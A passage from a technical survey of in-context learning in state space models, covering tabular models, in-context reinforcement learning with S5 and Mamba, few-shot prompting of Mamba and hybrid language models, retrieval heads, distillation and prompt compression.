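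Linear attention also looks weaker than it did in the TabFlex experiments. In *InducedTFMs*, Gobbi, Atienza and colleagues (2026) trained a version of TabICLv2, replacing only the softmax in its row attention with linear attention. With the same data and number of training steps, average AUC on 30 two-class datasets fell from 0.842 to 0.819, and the linear version did worse on 33 of 38 datasets.

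Their own model, InducedTFM, compresses the rows in another way. In each layer, 128 learned query vectors per column each take a softmax-weighted average over the labelled rows, and all rows then read from these averages. Because the learned vectors are the same for every table, the model can add each row's weight, exp(q·k), directly to a running sum. The summary therefore has a fixed size and doesn't depend on row order, even though it uses a softmax. InducedTFM beat the linear model on 35 of 38 datasets and roughly matched TabICLv2. It was 30 times faster than TabICLv2 on tables with 640,000 rows and 10 columns, but slower on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A version of TabPFNv2 with full attention was still the most accurate, beating both on 32 of 38 datasets.

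These designs save time but not necessarily memory. In the speed tests, the linear, induced and full-attention models all ran out of memory at the same table sizes. A non-causal model must keep a representation of every row while it works through its layers, which can take more memory than the summary saves.

Mamba now appears mostly as one part of a tabular model. *FEAT* (2026) combines a bidirectional Mamba with gated linear attention and reports competitive results on 12 datasets. *SOMTab* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses cross-attention to gather the unordered cells of a row or column into a few numbered slots. Mamba-2 then processes the slots, whose order is fixed, and softmax attention over the rows makes the final prediction. On the TALENT benchmark, SOMTab was 84.9% accurate, compared with 85.3% for a single TabICLv2 model, and was about eight times faster. This speed is not evidence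 for a long recurrence, because Mamba never processes the rows one after another and the row representations come mostly from the cross-attention. Accuracy fell when Mamba also replaced the final attention.

### Carrying the state from one episode to the next

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations, chooses actions and collects rewards. In-context reinforcement learning gives the agent several episodes to discover a hidden feature of each task, such as the location of a goal. A recurrent agent can improve over these episodes if its input includes past rewards and it keeps its state when an episode ends. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL², a standard way to train such an agent. Training maximises the total reward over K episodes, so exploring in the first episode increases that total if the agent uses what it finds in the others. The agent's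 actions determine which examples it gets, unlike in the slot-machine prompts of Arda and colleagues, where the model only had to predict rewards in a recorded history.

An agent has to clear its state when a new task begins. This was difficult for early SSMs because training data come in fixed-length blocks that often contain the end of one task and the start of another. S4 trains as a convolution with fixed weights, so it can't clear its state in the middle of a block.

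Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem for S5 by attaching a reset flag to each step of its recurrence. A step turns the state h into a h + b. Two successive steps, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), combine into a single step of the same form, (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂), so a GPU can combine neighbouring steps in parallel instead of processing them one by one. If the second step has its flag set, the combination is just (a₂, b₂), and everything before it disappears. The flag acts like a decay of 0 at a point that the environment marks. A selective SSM can learn such a reset by itself, as Mamba did at the switch symbol in the Markov chain experiments.

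Lu and colleagues first tested S5 on memory within a single task. S5 ran about six times as fast as a GRU on five hard tasks from the POPGym collection. On a task that requires repeating earlier observations, S5 scored 0.91 and the GRU scored −0.46. The GRU did slightly better on a noisy pendulum task.

They then tested in-context learning on a pole-balancing task whose observations and controls were scrambled differently for every agent. The agents had 16 trials to work out the scrambling. S5 outperformed the GRU while running twice as fast, and unlike the GRU, it still did well when the number of trials doubled to 32. In a larger experiment with several simulated bodies, S5 earned more reward than an LSTM and transferred to some unseen tasks, but not to swinging up a pendulum.

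These gains are over older recurrent networks. Lu and colleagues compared S5 with a Transformer only on a simple memory test, where both could get a perfect score. They left Transformers out of the other experiments because Transformers ran too slowly on long sequences.

### Mamba and Transformers on control tasks

*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) compares Mamba with a Transformer of similar size, both with 6 to 14 million parameters, using algorithm distillation. The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded all the attempts, from the first unskilled ones to the final skilled ones. They then trained both models to predict the next action from this history. On a new task, a model trained this way imitates the process of improvement.

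Mamba earned higher rewards on all four simulated robot tasks. Its lead was small for a reaching arm and a two-legged runner that had to find the right speed, and larger for pushing an object and steering a four-legged robot. The runner learned only when the context covered the whole recorded history, with one episode in eight kept, which by the listed settings is up to 50,000 steps. A shorter context worked better on the simpler reaching task.

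This is some evidence that Mamba can perform better than a Transformer, not just run more efficiently. But it comes from three training runs per model on four tasks, and Beaussant and Mounsif found Mamba easier to tune, so the Transformer might improve with a better training recipe. They did not measure speed. *ReLIC* (2024) showed that Transformers can also handle long histories in reinforcement learning, with contexts of 64,000 steps.

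Whether Mamba saves time depends on the task. *Decision Mamba* (2024) put Mamba into a Transformer-based agent and got competitive scores but no speed-up, because much of the time was spent exchanging data between the CPU and the GPU. A second 2024 paper with the same main title used Mamba as the long-term memory of a Transformer, and this hybrid ran 28 times faster than Transformer agents on a long task.

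Older recurrent networks still do well when histories are short. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), an LSTM was the best and fastest memory for five Atari games with a context of 160 steps, slightly ahead of Mamba and a Transformer. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) likewise found that a GRU did better than a Transformer or a non-selective SSM. Both papers tested memory within a task, not improvement across episodes.

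To learn across episodes, *METTA* (2026) condenses each finished episode into one vector and considers two ways of using these vectors later. A moving average has a fixed size but can't single out an earlier episode, while attention can retrieve the relevant one if the agent keeps all the vectors. Storing one vector per episode takes far less memory than a full cache with one entry per step, but the memory still grows with the number of episodes.

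## Pretrained language models: few-shot prompts and hybrid designs

Most of the models in the preceding sections trained on prompts designed to test them. A language model trains on ordinary text, and its users then give it a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples of the task they want done. Such a prompt might contain "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and then "Peru:". The model has usually learned the capitals already, so it only needs the examples to identify the task and the format of the answer. Picking one of a thousand familiar tasks takes about ten bits of information, far less than a regression on 20 inputs needs. SSMs do much better on these prompts than on ones that contain new facts the state has to hold, such as phone books.

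### Short tasks with a few examples

Grazzi and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba models 27 short tasks with five examples each, including translation, forming plurals, naming capitals and picking an element from a list. The largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, was about as accurate as Pythia and the 6-billion-parameter Transformer GPT-J, and came close to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It was also more accurate than an early version of RWKV of similar size. The comparison with Pythia is the fairest because Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same collection of text.

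These prompts do little to test the state's capacity. Five pairs of short words take a few dozen tokens, which is about the length at which Pythia's cache first becomes larger than Mamba's state. On the longer phone-book prompts used by Jelassi and colleagues, a much smaller Pythia model beat the same Mamba model.

Accuracy with five examples also doesn't show how much the examples helped, so Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, measured the percentage by which one, three or five examples raised accuracy over none. On five common-sense and science benchmarks, pretrained Mamba models gained on average 38% as much as Pythia models of similar size, and Mamba-2 models 82% as much. Halloran and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models with the same recipe on 242,000 instructions and answers, and the ratios rose to 81% for Mamba and 132%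 for Mamba-2.

A ratio of gains is a rough measure because it can rise when Pythia's gain falls, and a model that does well without examples has less room to improve. But after fine-tuning, every Mamba model except the smallest improved steadily as the number of examples grew. The largest had not done so before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning didn't change the size of its state, so a lack of memory can't have caused its earlier results.

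### Four architectures on the same text

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared much larger models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, and then a Transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion. Within each group, the models had the same training settings and similar parameter counts, so their training compute was roughly equal.

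The table gives accuracy in percent. The third column averages five tests of common sense and school science. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

| Training tokens | Model | Five standard tests | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 67.9 | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba | 68.1 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
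| 1.1 trillion | Mamba-2 | 68.6 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 68.1 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| 3.5 trillion | Hybrid | 70.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba and Mamba-2 matched the Transformer on the standard tests but scored barely above guessing on MMLU, even with five examples. Waleffe and colleagues then repeated MMLU without showing the answer options, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave its text the highest probability of the four. With five examples, Mamba scored 39.3%, Mamba-2 38.2% and the Transformer 39.2%, so the SSMs' low scores on the usual format were not due to a lack of knowledge.

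The difficulty therefore lay in the multiple-choice format. The model has to work out which of four options is right and then recall the letter next to it. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 nearly caught up. Waleffe and colleagues conclude that SSMs need more training to learn the format, but the longer runs also used larger batches and higher learning rates, which may have helped.

They also point to the Transformer's larger gain from the five examples in the longer runs. Their results show a gain of 4.4 points for the Transformer, 2.1 for the hybrid and 1.45 for the pure Mamba-2 model, though their text attributes the 1.45 to the hybrid. This is weak evidence that Transformers learn better from examples, since both of the other models already scored higher than the Transformer without any.

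In the phone book task, each prompt listed names and numbers, showed two questions with their answers, and then asked for one more number. The Transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still failed even after 3.5 trillion training tokens. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so its state had kept an inexact record of the entry. Naming the person before the phone book helped, but accuracy still declined before 4,096 tokens. Limited capacity does not explain these failures either, since 500 tokens contain at most about 9,000 bits and Mamba-2's recurrent state holds 58.7 million numbers.

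### Function vectors

If a few-shot prompt only has to identify a familiar task, a single vector should be enough to represent it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to find such a vector in a Transformer. The researchers ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average from the original prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task. The researchers summed the average outputs of the most effective heads to get the function vector, then tested it by adding it to the model's hidden values and measuring how well the model performed the task.

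Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tried a similar method on Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, each with 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 17 tasks that draw on memorised facts, such as naming a country's currency. Adding the average outputs of the most effective heads while the model processed prompts without examples improved Mamba's answers, especially when added in the middle layers, but had little effect on Mamba-2.

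Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 may learn from examples by a different mechanism, but the method could also have missed the vector. It treats a whole Mamba layer as one head, while a Mamba-2 layer has many, and it ranks heads by the effect of changing each one alone. If Mamba-2 spreads task information over many heads, no single head will stand out.

In the hybrids, the attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the averages to the Mamba heads raised accuracy slightly on the factual tasks but lowered it on a second group of 16 tasks, in which the model judged a property of a text passage, such as its sentiment. Function vectors mattered less for this second group in general.

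Mamba-2 and the hybrid Zamba2 also gained little from correct examples on the passage tasks. To test whether the models were using the examples, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels consistently, for instance by labeling every hateful comment "non-hate". Training doesn't teach a model the swapped labels, so it has to learn them from the prompt. All the models did so, and the Transformers improved most as the number of examples grew. Mamba-2 can therefore learn a new rule from its prompt, even though it gained little from examples of a rule it had already learned in training.

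### Heads that look up the answer

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced the difficulty with multiple-choice questions to a few heads. These heads look up the answer in two steps. If option B is "Access Point", a gather head first collects the option's letter and text at the line break that ends it. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head then compares the line breaks of the four options and retrieves the letter from the one that fits the question. The mechanism resembles an induction head, except that the first step summarises several tokens instead of one.

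Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in a Transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model. They tested the role of the heads that perform these steps by removing them or replacing them with attention. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model distilled from the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B, meaning it was trained to imitate that model.

| Model | Change | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
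| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Gather head removed | 66.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Aggregate head removed | 66.3 | 25.6 |
| Zamba2-7B, a hybrid | Nine attention heads disabled | 64.3 | 34.9 |
| Llamba-8B, layers distilled separately | One aggregate head from Llama put in | 33 | 44 |
| Llamba-8B, layers distilled separately | Layer 17 from Llama put in | 33 | 50 |

Removing the heads hardly affected tests of knowledge, so they matter for finding the answer in the prompt rather than for knowing it. The nine heads in Zamba2 are all in attention layers, although its many Mamba-2 layers could in principle serve the same function. In Llamba, replacing most other layers had little effect or made the score worse.

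The first two rows exaggerate how much a normal model depends on one head, because Bick and colleagues had already removed almost everything else that could do the lookup. In the full Llama model, accuracy on a list of 20 keys and values fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The Llamba experiment has a similar limitation, because each layer was trained separately to imitate the matching Llama layer, and a model whose layers train together can do much better.

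The heads were less precise in the SSMs. When Bick and colleagues wrote each layer's output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, the weights in Llama peaked sharply at the right line break, while those in the SSMs spread to neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba needed two such heads to keep 95% of its score, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%. Any of these states could easily store four answer options, so imprecise reading is a better explanation than lack of space. That explanation also fits the imprecise linear lookups that Arda and colleagues studied.

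### What a few attention layers add

The hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points, while the pure Mamba-2 model beat the Transformer by an average of 1.5 points. On MMLU, the hybrid trailed the Transformer until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the Transformer. After further training on longer texts, the hybrid answered phone-book questions perfectly, even with phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

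The hybrid does this with little memory. Groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so the four attention layers store 8,192 numbers per token, compared with 262,144 for the Transformer. The 24 Mamba-2 layers hold another 25.2 million numbers in their states. At 4,096 tokens, the total is 58.7 million, the same as in the pure Mamba-2 model's recurrent state. On shorter prompts, the hybrid stores less than the pure model, which fails at about 500 tokens. The hybrid's advantage at these lengths therefore comes from storing a separate key and value for each token of the phone book, not from a larger memory. On longer prompts, its key-value cache keeps growing, though 32 times more slowly than the Transformer's.

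Waleffe and colleagues chose the number of attention layers by training hybrids with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. Prediction error was lowest when about 8% of the layers (two of 24) used attention, and models with 840 million parameters gave the same result. No arrangement of the attention layers was clearly better than spacing them evenly. As in MambaFormer, a Mamba layer came first and made position encoding unnecessary. Omitting position encoding slightly improved the average score after the models trained on longer texts.

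Average prediction error may be a poor guide to how much attention a model needs for recall, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on recall. On 23 tasks with long prompts, the hybrid matched or slightly beat the Transformer on average, but it had trouble with three tasks that required answers from several documents.

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) chose individual attention heads to keep, instead of whole layers. They removed each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much this hurt performance on a key lookup task. They kept the most important heads, replaced the others with a form of Mamba-2, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. In the table, SWDE tests extraction from web pages and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

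| Attention heads kept | Key lookup (%) | SWDE (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 |
| 512, with the same distillation | 99.4 | 75.3 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
| Original model | 99.3 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 |

With ten attention heads, the hybrid reached 95% of the original model's average score on these four tasks and a fifth, predicting the last word of a passage. Including key lookup raises this figure, because Bick and colleagues used that task to choose the heads. Without key lookup, the hybrid reached 93% and the model with no attention reached 66%.

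MMLU improved much less than extraction did. Even with no attention heads, the distilled model scored 39.2%, well above guessing. With enough training, an SSM can thus learn most of what multiple-choice questions require, as Mamba-2 did between 1.1 and 3.5 trillion tokens. A handful of attention heads makes a large difference to extraction from a web page, which is more like the phone book task.

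Once the model had those heads, Bick and colleagues could cut the state dimension of its SSM layers from 64 to 8 with limited loss. The 20 most important heads were spread over 11 layers, so a hybrid that uses attention in whole layers either misses some of them or includes many heads that contribute little to recall.

Developers have adopted several of these designs. Wang and colleagues list Jamba, Samba, Zamba2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H among the models that stack attention layers with Mamba or Mamba-2 layers. Zamba2-1.2B has six attention layers and 37 Mamba-2 layers. Hymba instead combines the two within each layer, running 25 attention heads in parallel with one Mamba head. *State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) cites recent Qwen and Kimi models as examples that use Gated DeltaNet or its variants. The published scores of such models are weak evidence of what attention adds,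 because the models also differ in training data and size. Zamba2's small gains on the passage tasks show that attention layers don't guarantee strong few-shot learning.

### Compressing the prompt for a Transformer

An SSM can also compress a long prompt for an ordinary Transformer. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, the Boa Compressor. A Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters reads the text once and produces one output vector per token. Boa keeps only every fourth, eighth or sixteenth vector and converts each into a key and a value for every layer of a Qwen3 model. Qwen3's weights don't change, and it attends to these keys and values as it would to its own cache.

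Serra Ortega and colleagues trained Boa so that Qwen3's answers from the compressed text would match its answers from the full text. They compared it with Activation Beacon, which uses the Transformer itself as the compressor. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the first two rows are averages over six sets of questions.

| Questions | Full text | No text | Boa, 4× | Boa, 16× | Beacon, 4× | Beacon, 16× |
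|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets used in training | 73.6 | 9.1 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| New datasets | 60.3 | 13.1 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| Relation extraction only | 77.8 | 9.7 | 61.7 | 53.6 | 75.3 | 74.4 |

Boa loses little on familiar kinds of questions and is more than ten times as fast as Beacon on long texts. The two are about equal on new datasets, but Boa falls far behind on one of them, relation extraction, which requires copying exact words from the text, as one would expect from an SSM. All methods received the same additional pretraining data, but Boa is at a disadvantage because its encoder is a separate model that had previously been trained on far less text than Qwen3.

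Boa's compressed cache still grows with the text, at a sixteenth of the usual rate or faster, so its memory is not fixed in size. Boa's SSM doesn't have to carry everything to the end of the text, because Qwen3 can also use vectors from earlier points. The experiments covered document question answering and summarisation, not few-shot prompts.

*Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses few-shot prompts to a fixed size in order to choose the best 50 examples from a larger pool. The value of an example depends on which others appear with it, so the method has to test many sets, and running a Transformer on every set takes a lot of compute. Several SSMs, one for each group of the Transformer's layers, therefore turn a set of examples into keys and values for 16 tokens, which the Transformer uses to answer test questions. Each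 example's score is the average result of the random sets that contained it, and the method selects the highest-scoring examples.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this selection beat BRIDGE, the best of the other methods, by an average of 6.5 points over five tasks and used about a fourteenth of the compute. Accuracy was 95.9% compared with 89.9% on sentiment classification, and 81.8% compared with 70.8% on modular addition.

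The compression appears to lose almost no information. With 50 or 75 examples, the Transformer's output after compression differed by less than 0.7% from its output on the full prompt, and with 1,000 examples by less than 1.8%. This is surprising because the SSMs are not selective and their recurrence never multiplies an input by its label, so only a small network that reads the final state can relate the two.

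One explanation is that these tasks need only a small summary. Another is that the compressor learns the task itself, since Zhang and colleagues train or fine-tune it for each task. It could then produce suitable keys and values for sentiment classification regardless of the examples in the prompt. Swapping the labels in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the compressed prompt conveys the examples, the Transformer's answers should change with the labels.

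### A cache that stops growing

State Space Attention, designed by Çakar and Pehlevan, stores exact keys and values, but only a limited number of them. Despite its name, it has no linear recurrence and is not an SSM in the sense used here. The version with 400 million parameters can read 576 tokens at a time, divided into 36 chunks of 16. Two of these are the current chunk and the one before it, and the other 34 are older chunks held in memory. When a chunk leaves the two-chunk window, a small second network, the scorer, compares it with the 34 in memory and discards whichever of the 35 scores lowest. The model must therefore select what to keep before the question arrives, as an SSM does.

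Discarding chunks makes training difficult because the model gets no ordinary training signal from a discarded chunk. Çakar and Pehlevan therefore replay some of the model's errors with a discarded chunk put back. If the answer improves, they train the scorer to keep that chunk. In short test runs, neither of two models trained without this step learned retrieval. But the full method worked in only one of three runs, so training remains unreliable.

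They pretrained all their models on the same 15 billion tokens, then trained them for the same number of steps on retrieval and reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last column. The first two tasks use prompts of 8,000 tokens. In the third, the model has to follow a chain of 16 lookups in a random string that fits within 576 tokens.

| Model | Key lookup in stories | RULER, a long-prompt benchmark | Chain of 16 lookups | Perplexity |
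|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 99.9 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 20.5 |
| Transformer, last 576 tokens only | 8.1 | 14.6 | 99.5 | 20.3 |
| State Space Attention | 96.6 | 56.4 | 99.5 | 23.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.5 | 68.9 | 25.6 | 18.8 |

Choosing which tokens to keep works far better than keeping the most recent ones. Gated DeltaNet, which has a matrix state, does even better on both long-prompt tasks and nearly matches full attention on key lookup. So after direct training, a modern recurrent layer can retrieve single facts from 8,000 tokens of text.

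Gated DeltaNet stays near chance on the chain of lookups, where any model with separate keys and values can access the whole string exactly. Training may be part of the reason, since a Transformer pretrained on shorter texts also scored about 26% with the shared training settings but solved the task once Çakar and Pehlevan raised its learning rate.

The comparison holds data and parameter counts fixed but not compute, since each pretraining step took 3.6 to 6 times as long for State Space Attention as for the Transformer. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise.

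State Space Attention has the highest perplexity because its scorer fills the memory with old chunks that might answer a later question, which leaves little recent text for predicting the next word. When Çakar and Pehlevan replaced the 12 lowest-scoring old chunks with the 12 most recent ones, without retraining, perplexity fell from 23.1 to 21.0.
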